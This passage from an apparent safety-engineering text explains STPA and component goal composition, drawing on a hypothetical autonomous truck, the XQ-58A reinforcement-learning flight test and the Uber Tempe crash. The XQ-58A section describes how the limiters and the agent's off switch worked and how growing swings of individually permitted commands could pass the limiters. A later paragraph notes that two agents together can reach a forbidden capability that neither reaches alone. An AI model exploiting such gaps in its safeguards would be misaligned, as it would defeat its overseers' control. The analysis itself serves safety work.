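In the last step, analysts use the unsafe control actions and more detailed knowledge of the design to develop loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The controller may have received false or late feedback, it may follow a bad rule, or some part of it may have broken. Analysts also look for cases in which the controller gives the right command but nothing carries it out, for instance because the brakes have failed. STPA therefore treats broken components as one kind of cause among several.

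In one scenario for U4, the nose dips during braking and the person leaves the camera's view. The planner's process model then shows an empty road, and its rule for an empty road is to release the brakes. The component goal must therefore specify that the planner treats a person who leaves the picture during braking as still there until the camera shows that the spot is empty. Scenarios can also lead to a design change, a test case or a limit for an on-board monitor to enforce, as in one study of an uncrewed aircraft flying in formation.

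The numbers let a reader trace L1 to H1, then to U4, then to the scenario of the dipping camera, and finally to a rule in the planner. They also let an engineer trace the rule back to the loss. Suppose a programmer wants to save processing time by deleting the planner's memory of people it no longer sees. The rule is marked U4, which leads back to H1 and L1, so the programmer can see that the memory is there to keep someone alive. Several hazards can lead to the same loss, and one goal can guard against several hazards. Engineers have to update the lists whenever the design changes, or the links will no longer match the truck.

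### An aborted landing

The truck's planner made its mistake alone, but many accidents with supervised machines happen only when two controllers go wrong together. John Thomas's teaching example shows how STPA handles such cases. Bowers and Thomas work through it step by step in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*.

The aircraft resembles the X-47B, an uncrewed jet designed to operate from an aircraft carrier alongside crewed aircraft. An onboard autonomous controller flies the aircraft, and a remote operator supervises. The controller can command a waveoff, which aborts the landing. The operator can command a forced landing, which overrides the controller's decision.

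A waveoff is usually the cautious choice. It becomes an unsafe control action when the aircraft has too little fuel left to go round again. The analysts then ask why the controller would command it in those circumstances, and the answer has three parts:

- Its rule is to abort immediately if the crosswind is too strong for a landing.
- Its process model says that the crosswind is too strong.
- Its feedback says that the aircraft has a large sideslip at altitude, meaning that it is moving partly sideways through the air.

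The controller has no measurement of the crosswind at the deck. Its designers assumed that sideslip at a certain height would be about the same as crosswind at the deck. The wind at that height can be quite different from the wind at the deck, so the aircraft may abort a landing it could have made.

The operator should step in at this point, so the analysts repeat the procedure one level up. The unsafe control action is now that the operator does not force the landing when fuel is low. The operator knows that fuel is low and has a report that the crosswind at the deck is acceptable. The aircraft has confirmed that it will land, but without accounting for crosswind. It does not send the operator its crosswind estimate, because someone considered that redundant. The operator therefore expects a landing and sees no reason to override the aircraft.

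The aircraft then aborts the landing without warning. If the operator tells it to land again, it will abort again for the same reason. The operator may instead work out what is happening and force the landing, but late and with less fuel left.

No part failed. The sensors measured the sideslip correctly, the software followed its rule, the report from the deck was accurate, and the operator acted reasonably on what the screens showed. The operator was right about the wind but wrong about what the aircraft would do. The aircraft's model of the wind was wrong, and the operator could have corrected it if the design had provided a way to pass the information on.

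Bowers and Thomas list flaws across the whole system, and each one suggests a component goal. The carrier could send the aircraft its measured crosswind. The controller could wait for a reading at lower altitude before aborting, or warn the operator first and give the reason. It could also weigh the wind against the fuel instead of always putting the wind first. The operator's procedures could specify when to force a landing. The crosswind measurement is a better remedy than a new procedure because it removes the false estimate, while a procedure relies on a person noticing the problem in the last moments of an approach.

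### The XQ-58A study

Bowers, a flight test engineer with the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas applied STPA to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, before its first flight under algorithms that the Air Force Research Laboratory had trained by machine learning. The aircraft flew for three hours from Eglin in Florida on 25 July 2023 (ASDNews, *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft*, 2023).

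The algorithms, called agents, were neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. They took in the state of the aircraft, the safety limits and the positions of other objects, and commanded vertical acceleration, roll rate and throttle. They had learned to fly by training in simulation. The agents and the aircraft came from completely separate development programmes.

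The test team had three layers of protection. First, the aircraft's computer clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range and switched the agent off if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. Second, the agent had learned in training to stay within limits and would disable itself if it exceeded them. Third, under the test procedures, a remote pilot could switch the agent off at any time and had to do so at certain limits, and the team had a briefing on how the agent might misbehave.

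Analysts worked on this arrangement in three sessions. The first took four days, including training in STPA, and covered only the aircraft. The second took five days and added the agent, and the third took two days and covered the agent in more detail. Their control structure included the software, a test conductor, a remote pilot, an autonomy operator and the pilot of a chase plane. They assumed that the neural network could command anything at any time and asked whether the protections around it would be enough, without trying to explain its decisions.

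The command limiters checked each command separately, so they would let through a dangerous combination of commands if each was within its range. For example, an aircraft can generally withstand less of a pull-up while it is rolling. The limiters also did not take earlier commands into account, so an agent could command a roll to the left, then a larger one to the right, and so on in growing swings, and each command would pass. As with Leveson's two valves, the safety rule needed here applies to several commands together.

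The mechanism for switching the agent off had a different weakness. The team could not easily change its limits, so they could test it only by flying up to the real limit. Testers would have liked to set a false limit well inside the real one, fly past it and see whether the agent switched off. According to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the original mechanisms also could not easily enforce the range of speeds and altitudes cleared for the test, so the aircraft needed a new mechanism.

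The remote pilot, like the operator in the carrier example, lacked feedback. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on without the agent being in control, and the pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The pilot might therefore rely on the agent to fly the aircraft when it was not in control. The abstract describes such scenarios as potentially catastrophic and adds that a scripted manoeuvre for handing the aircraft back safely to the pilot introduced unforeseen risks.

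According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the analysis uncovered another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The analysis came after the required airworthiness and safety reviews, which had missed all 50.

Other methods might also have found these issues. A group of experts taking a fresh look for eleven days would probably have found something whatever method they used, and Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has an interest in the outcome. The content of the findings is better evidence for STPA than their number. Unsafe combinations of permitted commands and a misleading mode display are interactions among working parts, which is what STPA is supposed to find. The successful flight does not show how serious the issues were, because one flight could easily have gone well without the changes.

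### When the design is already fixed

Nearly all the changes to the XQ-58A test were procedural, because it was too late to redesign the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas call some of the remedies "band-aids". They say extra test procedures can deal with the concerns but tend to be heavy-handed, and they recommend doing STPA during design.

The team with the scale-model A320 had the same experience. It examined 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions. In one, the operator retracts the flaps, which help the wings produce lift at low speed, while the aircraft is flying slowly. The operator might do this because the display shows the wrong airspeed or does not mark the stall speed. Marking the stall speed would address this directly, but the listed remedies were for the operator and team to know the stall speed, check the airspeed against a second display and say each action aloud before taking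 it. The team managed some small display changes, but most of its remedies became checklist items, training or other procedures.

A procedure is easy to write, but someone has to remember it on every flight. If the same problem had been found a year or two earlier, a line of software might have fixed it. Similarly, a developer who discovers U1 while designing the truck can give the planner an estimate of visibility, but one who discovers it in the week before fielding can only tell the depot to keep the truck in when it looks foggy.

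### Comparisons with other analyses

STPA is an alternative to several older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts one by one, list the ways each can fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Flight testers usually use test hazard analysis, in which they list hazards, causes, effects and precautions on a worksheet and rate each hazard's likelihood and severity.

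Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money.

McCafferty and Bumgardner, who did not help invent STPA, give a more mixed account. They think it is likely to reveal more risks than a test hazard analysis and to produce more thorough precautions. Leaving out probabilities also helped, because it kept people from dismissing a case with "the operator would never do that" and led them to ask when the operator might. But the work took significantly longer than a test hazard analysis, in addition to the 10 to 15 hours of study they needed to feel comfortable with the method. They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with STPA. For instance, it prompted a discussion of battery capacity, but they could not use it to determine whether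 they had chosen the right batteries.

The two accounts of how much effort STPA takes probably differ because one compares it with a test hazard analysis, which is fairly short, and the other with a complete set of fault trees for an airliner, which is enormous.

The team also limited what its results show by dropping any unsafe control action that depended on several earlier failures, reasoning that other layers of protection should prevent those. This makes the work manageable, but Perrow thought such combinations of failures would defeat those layers.

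*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides the most favourable evidence. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and three other aviation bodies learned STPA and tried it on real systems that had already been through the standard assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and more than two thirds gave the same answer to each survey question about the method's value. Opinions gathered at the end of a training project are weak evidence, but the report also describes two comparisons that provide stronger evidence.

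In one comparison, separate teams of professionals analysed the same cooling system using STPA, fault trees and FMEA. None knew that the real system had gone on to have catastrophic incidents. Only the STPA team identified the design flaws responsible, which included automation that behaved unsafely in certain conditions and hidden assumptions about the operators.

The other concerns an engine control system for large aircraft. By 2014 it had passed the usual reviews and two years of flight tests. Analysts using STPA then found that a single cause could produce a catastrophic failure. They also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the design had to change. Other aircraft had control systems with the same intended functions, which regulators approved without STPA. Such a system later shut down both engines unexpectedly in service on two occasions, in the way the analysis had predicted.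 A prediction made years before the event is much better evidence than a longer list of hazards. However, the account of the match comes from Thomas, whose report lists some 60 uses of STPA, nearly all of them successes.

### The case for failure-based methods

One published comparison contradicts the handbook and supports the older methods. Sulaman and co-authors compared an FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system with an STPA of the same system and concluded that the two "deliver similar analysis results". This is plausible for a fairly compact system. An engineer who asks how the braking function could go wrong, and counts "brakes when it should not" as a failure, will find many of the cases that an STPA analyst finds. FMEA also allows engineers to treat a bad software rule as a failure mode, though it does less than STPA to prompt them to look for one.

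Thomas and Van Houdt describe a helicopter project at Bell in which engineers used STPA alongside the older, standard methods and meant to add its findings to the standard documents. Some of the unsafe behaviour did not fit in those documents, even after the engineers knew about it, because the standard methods allowed only certain types of cause.

A stronger argument for the older methods is that they produce numbers. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can use a fault tree to estimate how often the unwanted event will occur. Certification of large airliners relies on such estimates, and a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. STPA produces no probabilities. The team with the scale model found 73 unsafe control actions but could not tell from the method which was the most likely. Analysts can rank such actions by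 the seriousness of the loss, but in many systems a large share of them lead to someone's death. The Department of Defense notes that a team can add a risk assessment to the results, though the figures must come from another source.

Leveson and Thomas reply that such numbers are often falsely reassuring. The manufacturer of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. An environmental control system was supposed to open valves to remove the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move.

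Both sides are partly right. A failure probability is useful for a brake valve, which fails in known ways and has years of records. Nobody has comparable records of how often designers mistake sideslip for crosswind, so a fault tree that includes this error would rely on a guess, and its result would be no more reliable than that guess. A developer who can afford both would do well to use FMEA and fault trees for the hardware, and STPA for the software, the people and the connections between them. The scale-model team did roughly this, leaving component failures to an existing analysis.

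STPA also depends on the people who do it, which is a more awkward limitation. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' skill in the method and with which experts take part. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and that learning this role usually takes years of leading large projects. They also say that FAA staff do not yet have enough experience to judge such analyses when companies submit them.

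An assessor without that experience can still check that every hazard has unsafe control actions under it, every unsafe control action has a scenario, and every scenario leads to a requirement or a stated reason for not having one. But these links can all be present even if the lists of hazards, unsafe control actions or scenarios are incomplete. If nobody doing the analysis knew that the truck's nose dips under braking, that scenario would be missing and the links would still look complete. An assessor should therefore also ask who took part in the analysis and whether any of them had driven the truck.

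## Dividing a system safety goal among the components

The STPA of the supply truck gave the planner the goal of commanding braking early enough for it to start within 0.5 s of detection. The planner cannot meet this goal alone, because the perception program uses part of the half second before it reports a person to the planner, and the brakes use another part after the planner's command. Somebody has to divide the time among the three components, which may come from different companies.

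Each component also needs a goal stated in terms of what it does. "No collision" is a sensible goal for a truck, but a brake only presses pads against a disc on command, so its goal should be something like "reach 5 m/s² within 0.2 s of the command", which an engineer can test on a bench. The hard part is choosing component goals that together yield the safety goal, and Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how to do this.

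### Finding the components that matter

Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that builds on goal refinement, the division of goals into subgoals. Their paper *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (2008) adds ways to find the relevant components and decide how they should share the goal.

Indirect control path analysis identifies the components that affect the subject of the safety goal, either directly or through other components. The truck's goal is about the distance between the truck and a person. The brakes, motor and steering change that distance directly. The planner affects it by commanding them, the perception program by reporting to the planner, and the camera by supplying pictures. The computer's scheduler affects it too, because it decides when each program runs, and so do the depot staff who load the truck,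 because a heavier load can lengthen the stopping distance. *Controlling interactions at the system-level*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, also calls for developers to consider how the limits of one element affect another, such as how the choice of sensor affects the program that classifies objects.

A goal coverage strategy then guides how the analysts write component goals along these paths. They have to decide, for example, whether to assign the whole goal to one component or share it among several. Suppose an elevator must never move with its doors open, and one controller runs the motor while another runs the doors. If only the motor controller has a goal, which is to start only when the doors are shut, the doors can still open once the elevator is moving. The team can add a goal for the door controller, which is to open the doors only when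 the elevator is at rest. Even with both goals, the elevator can move with its doors open if both controllers check at the same instant. The motor controller finds the doors shut, the door controller finds the elevator at rest, and both go ahead. A lock that only one controller can hold at a time would prevent this, but neither component goal requires one.

Black and Koopman tried their method on an elevator with distributed controllers and on a semi-autonomous car.

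### Composable and emergent goals

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, went on to define mathematically when such a division succeeds. As Rushby summarises the scheme, they look for component goals that are together equivalent to the safety goal. Write *G* for the safety goal, *G*₁ to *G*ₙ for the component goals, ∧ for "and" and ⇔ for "is equivalent to". The goal is composable if

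*G* ⇔ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ

If the goal is emergent, the component goals are not enough, and the equivalence holds only with an extra term:

*G* ⇔ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ∧ *X*

*X* is the part of the safety goal that the component goals together do not cover. The team may not know what is in it. Black and Koopman identify special cases in which analysts can still partly divide an emergent goal, and the aim is then to make *X* as small as possible. In the elevator, *X* includes the rule that the two controllers never act at the same instant.

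To be equivalent to the safety goal, the component goals must be strong enough to ensure it but no stronger than it requires. A rule that the truck never exceeds 5 m/s would easily let it stop within 30 m, but the trip would take 40 minutes, and the deadline is 15 minutes.

Strictly speaking, even a good division usually fails the second demand. The truck's safety goal limits the sum of the three delays to 0.5 s. Separate limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 s ensure this, but the truck can also meet the goal when a component exceeds its limit. For example, brakes that take 0.25 s are harmless if the perception program takes only 0.1 s. No set of fixed limits on the separate delays is equivalent to a limit on their sum. Teams accept the extra strictness because it lets them work separately. For safety, only the first demand is essential, and a remainder is dangerous when it breaks that demand.

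Similarly, *Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and Illium, 2024) defines emergent effects in groups of software agents in terms of mismatches between the true specification of the whole and its local approximation, such as the separate rewards that agents receive in training. According to the blog Failure First, Cosimo Spera has proved that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, for example when the capability needs two ingredients and each agent has one. The theorem implies that a group is not necessarily safe just because each member is, but it does not establish how often real agents have such complementary abilities.

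### The truck's time budget

The truck's developers divide the half second among three components. The perception program has 0.2 s after the camera takes a picture to report any person in it. The planner has 0.1 s to turn a confirmed detection into a brake command. The brakes have 0.2 s after the command to start slowing the truck at 5 m/s². With a total delay of half a second, the truck can stop from 15 m/s in exactly the 30 m it can see.

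The word "confirmed" causes trouble. Suppose the perception program wrongly reports a person in one picture out of 1,000. It processes a picture every 0.2 s, or 4,000 in an 800-second trip, so the truck brakes hard about four times per trip when nobody is there. The planner's programmers therefore make the planner wait for three detections in a row before braking. If the errors are independent, false braking falls to about once in 250,000 trips. They are probably not independent, because a shadow that looks like a person in one picture is likely to look like one in the next, but the change still helps.

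The second and third pictures add 0.4 s, which raises the total delay to 0.9 s:

*d* = (15 × 0.9) + 15²/(2 × 5) = 13.5 + 22.5 = 36 m

If the camera first sees a person 30 m away, the truck has 16.5 m left when it starts to slow. Its speed when it reaches the person is

√(15² − 2 × 5 × 16.5) = √60 ≈ 7.7 m/s

or 28 km/h. Every component has met its own limit. The perception program reported each picture within 0.2 s, the planner gave its command within 0.1 s of the third detection, and the brakes responded within 0.2 s. The waiting fell between the perception program's limit and the planner's, so no test of either would have included it.

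The delay grows to 1.3 s if the perception program misses the person in the second picture, because the planner then starts counting again and needs detections in the third, fourth and fifth. The truck then reaches the person at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. A perception program that finds people in 90% of pictures may well meet its specification, but it will detect the same person in all of the first three pictures in only 73% of cases.

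Once someone has noticed the gap, it is easy to close in the written requirements. The developers can start the planner's clock at the first detection, which rules out the waiting. If they want to keep the waiting, they can have the perception program process a picture every 0.067 s, or they can slow the truck down. With a delay of 0.9 s, the truck can stop within 30 m from about 13.4 m/s, but at that speed it arrives 4 seconds before its deadline instead of 100 seconds before. The planner's programmers cannot choose among these options alone, because the perception team or the outpost waiting for supplies would bear the consequences.

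### What subsystem monitors caught and missed

Black and Koopman also tested how well component goals substitute for safety goals. They used indirect control path analysis to derive goals for the main subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle, then monitored these goals and those of the whole vehicle while an implementation of the vehicle ran.

Some violations of the vehicle's safety goals also triggered a subsystem monitor, and others did not. Black and Koopman call the latter false negatives and conclude that the subsystem goals do not fully compose the original goal. One such case is enough to support this conclusion, because *X* cannot be empty if every *Gᵢ* held while *G* failed. The truck with the patient planner would also produce a false negative, since a monitor on the stopping distance would raise an alarm while the three component monitors would not.

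Monitoring at both levels also revealed safety-related errors that testers might not have noticed. The truck example suggests how they could miss one. If the brakes take 0.3 s instead of 0.2 s at 10 m/s, the truck stops in 16 m. An observer on board would hardly feel the extra tenth of a second, but a brake monitor would record it. At 15 m/s, the truck with the same fault needs 31.5 m to stop, which is beyond its sensing range.

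The experiment supports monitoring both levels, but it cannot show that the remainder is small. A monitor detects only violations of written goals, so if the list of safety goals for the whole vehicle is incomplete, an accident can happen without either set of monitors detecting a violation.

### Assuming and guaranteeing

The truck's component goals failed because they omitted what each component relied on. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the established remedy, assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers verify that component A guarantees a property *p* assuming its surroundings deliver *q*, and that component B guarantees *q* assuming its surroundings deliver *p*. When A and B run together, each becomes part of the other's surroundings, and under certain technical conditions the pair guarantees both *p* and *q*.

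Suppose the planner brakes smoothly as long as the camera keeps everyone in view, and the camera keeps everyone in view as long as the truck brakes smoothly. Each guarantee relies on the other, but the reasoning is sound if what each component does at one moment depends only on what the other did earlier. If the truck starts with the camera level and everyone in view, the planner brakes smoothly at the next moment, which keeps the camera level and everyone in view at the moment after that. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither component can be the first to break its guarantee.

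The argument fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If a truck is guaranteed to move once its remote operator has confirmed, and the operator is guaranteed to confirm once the truck has moved, both guarantees can hold forever while the truck stands still. Gleirscher and Kugele credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with distinguishing properties stating that something bad never happens from those stating that something good eventually does.

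Assume-guarantee reasoning is also hard to apply when two companies develop A and B for general use without knowing of each other, because it then takes luck or what Rushby calls "unusual prescience" for their assumptions and guarantees to match. He proposes working out the weakest assumptions under which a component can do its job. A team that wants to use the component then has a definite list to check.

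Rushby demonstrates this on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. Two identical processors receive the same input and do the same calculation, and a checker shuts them down if their results differ. He started with no assumptions and used a model checker, a program that searches systematically for ways to violate a stated property. Each time it found a violation, he added an assumption that ruled it out and ran the model checker again, until the design passed with four assumptions.

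Two of these exclude double faults, such as both processors failing and producing the same wrong answer, which may be too improbable to matter. Another concerns a case that is easier to overlook, in which the part that distributes the input sends different wrong values to two healthy processors, and they happen to produce the same wrong result. On the truck, each processor might receive a different damaged picture, neither of which shows the person ahead. Both would report a clear road, and the checker would find that they agree. Rushby removes this problem by having the processors pass on their inputs as well as their results, so the checker can compare both. The fourth assumption is that the distributor never sends the same wrong value to both processors. Duplicating processors cannot ensure that, and two planners that share one dirty camera would have the same weakness.

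### Unanticipated requirements and interactions

An unwritten assumption also explains the failure that Rushby expresses as A∥B ⊢ P and A∥C ⊢ Q, but A∥B∥C ⊬ P. On the truck, the planner (A) and brakes (B) together guarantee a stop for any registered person, and the planner and camera (C) together guarantee that everyone in the picture is registered, but with all three, the truck releases the brakes when its nose dips. The proof about the planner and brakes relied on the assumption that a registered person stays registered until the truck has stopped. With no camera in the model, nothing could violate that assumption, so nobody wrote it down. If it had been written down, the camera's engineers would have had to guarantee it and would have had a reason to find out how braking affects the picture. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) likewise warn that when a large model of a physical system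 is split into parts, results proved for the components do not always carry over to the whole.

Rushby calls this an unanticipated interaction. The team had the right requirement, P, but missed a way the parts could interact to violate it. An unanticipated requirement is a property S that nobody thought of. The truck's developers might prove that it always stops in time and never consider that it must not stop on a railway crossing. S may be hard to think of because it belongs to the whole system and has no equivalent in the terms used to describe the components. The developers would have found the failure if they had tried to verify S.

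These problems need different remedies. More proofs of P and Q will never reveal S, and the best chance of finding it is a hazard analysis with people who know the truck's surroundings. Engineers can address unanticipated interactions more directly, and *Composing Safe Systems* classifies them by the path they take.

Some interactions between components follow an unintended path, as when one program overwrites another's memory or monopolises the processor. Aircraft once avoided most of this by giving the autopilot and the flight management system separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data but could not stop the other system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many such functions on shared computers, so engineers use partitioning, which protects each program as if it had its own computer. Partitioning also lets them add a component without invalidating what they have already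 proved about the others, as far as those results depend on the computer. But components can also affect each other physically. Rushby mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which a wiring diagram would not show as connected. In 2000, debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured tank and a fatal crash. The truck's dipping nose is also a physical interaction, so partitioning its software would not have helped.

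Other interactions take a known path but involve unexpected behaviour. *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (Mezic, Boesch and colleagues, 2011), notes from a workshop in which Koopman took part, gives an example with two driver-assistance features that are safe separately. When the car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle, adaptive cruise control speeds up to follow it, while collision avoidance tries to slow down. Engineers can verify the intended behaviour on such paths and add monitors or wrappers that block any other behaviour. Rushby warns that blocking only turns a malfunction into a loss of function. That is a good trade only if another component can take over.

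The assumptions can also form long chains. *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety* (2025) extends STPA with "conditional promises", in which each controller's promise includes what it requires from other controllers. An assessor can then trace which promises lapse if one controller breaks its promise.

### Rushby's criticism of the remainder

Rushby criticises the search for component goals and a small *X* in one line, saying that it seems to rest on an "impoverished view of how local goals compose when components interact". He does not develop the point, and he repeated it unchanged in a 2013 version of his slides.

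Rushby may have had something like assume-guarantee reasoning in mind. Suppose the planner brakes smoothly (*p*) if the camera keeps everyone in view (*q*), and the camera keeps everyone in view if the planner brakes smoothly. Joining the component goals "if *q* then *p*" and "if *p* then *q*" with "and" does not yield *p* and *q*, because both goals are also met when the truck brakes roughly and the camera loses everyone. The assume-guarantee rule can derive *p* and *q* because it also uses the order of events in time. An analyst who only joins goals with "and" would have to put the missing step into *X*, although it is provable. To that extent Rushby is right, and some of the seemingly mysterious remainder is there only because the method of combining goals is weak.

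The criticism is less convincing against the method as a whole. Indirect control path analysis looks for interactions before anyone writes the component goals, and the analyst can include assumptions in those goals. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves the properties that engineers give it but has no place to record that there may be others. Black and Koopman's *X* provides that place, and their monitors gave evidence from a running vehicle that *X* was not empty. A developer can use assumptions and guarantees to reduce *X*, and monitoring to look for what is left.

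A more serious problem is that a team cannot tell whether it has minimised *X*, because nobody can measure something unknown. Rushby himself points to a rough substitute in *Emergence* (Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini, 2010), which treats emergence as a new source of failures. *Emergence* proposes that engineers rate their ignorance about each part as low, medium or high, then use rules to work out how much ignorance this implies about the whole system. If the result is too high, the team can replace the part it understands least with a simpler one. The ratings are guesses, but they at least direct attention to the parts most likely to cause surprises.

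### The Uber accident in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system and one human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail how the software's decisions combined.

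The car was doing about 71 km/h when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
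| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along that lane and standing still |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would usually continue along it. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. It is reasonable for a classifier to change its answer as better data arrive and for a path predictor to rely on an object's history, but the combination of the two failed to detect that she was crossing.

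This was an interaction in Rushby's sense, but a requirement was also missing. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned such people no typical goal, and it could not predict that they would cross unless it consistently classified them as pedestrians.

At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, much as the truck's programmers made their planner wait for three detections. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

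After the second had passed, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 63 km/h, and braked afterwards.

The car had enough time to stop. It was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop if its deceleration rises to 7 m/s² as gradually as Uber's limit required.

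Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. The NTSB nevertheless found that Uber had switched off a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also going about 69 km/h when the braking would have started, which is the highest speed at which the system was designed to protect pedestrians.

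Uber's design relied on the operator to handle whatever its software did not. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash.

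This ranking seems too generous to Uber as an account of the system, even if it is fair for the last six seconds. Van Lamsweerde calls a goal assigned to a person an expectation, and somebody has to check that the person meets it. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two to one less than five months before the crash, while Cruise used two. The NTSB itself describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her plenty of opportunity to become complacent.

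According to the NTSB, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. Most of Uber's later changes were to the connections between components. The software now kept an object's history when its class changed and could brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed available during automated driving, so the incompatibility could have been solved earlier. Uber also restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

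## Setting safety requirements for learned components

An engineer can test the truck's brakes on a bench and time how long the perception program takes to report a person. Testing whether the program reports every person is much harder. The program is a neural network, a learned component whose behaviour comes from training on labelled pictures instead of written rules, and nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a person.

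### Why nobody can specify a person

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why developers use machine learning in safety-critical systems: nobody can program the function by hand, and a trained model can also do well on inputs outside its training data. The first reason also largely rules out a specification, because an engineer who could define a person in a picture precisely enough to check the network would have little need for it.

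The training data replace the definition, hence the slogan "data is the new specification". But labelled pictures specify the correct output only for the cases they contain. They don't specify whether the network should report someone half hidden behind a gate, or a reflection in a shop window. Two people may also label the same picture differently, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that training cannot remove the resulting error.

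Engineers can argue that some conventional programs may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think a network doing a real-world task is unlikely ever to be free of faults, because its failures are too easy to find. A requirement for a network therefore has to allow some errors, and someone has to decide which ones and how many.

Average accuracy is a poor basis for that decision. At 15 m/s, the truck needs the full 30 m to stop, so it can't stop in time if the program misses a person in the first picture. At 10 m/s, it stops in 15 m and covers 2 m between pictures, so it can still stop in time if the program misses the person in seven pictures in a row.

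Two networks that both find people 90% of the time can differ greatly in how often the truck fails to stop in time, depending on its speed. Network A misses each person in a random tenth of the pictures. Network B finds nine people out of ten in every picture but never finds the tenth, who wears dark clothes. At 15 m/s, the truck fails to stop in time for one person in ten with either network. At 10 m/s, it still fails for one person in ten with network B, but with network A it fails only after eight misses in a row, which happens once in 100 million encounters.

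Bensalem and colleagues improve on a simple average by weighting each input *x* by *O*(*x*), the probability of meeting it in use:

error = Σ *O*(*x*) × [1 if the network is wrong about *x*, otherwise 0]

This corrects for a test set with too few people in dark clothes, but it still counts missing a person 200 m away as heavily as missing one 20 m away. It also does not show whether the misses come one at a time or several in a row.

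### From a hazard to a bounding box

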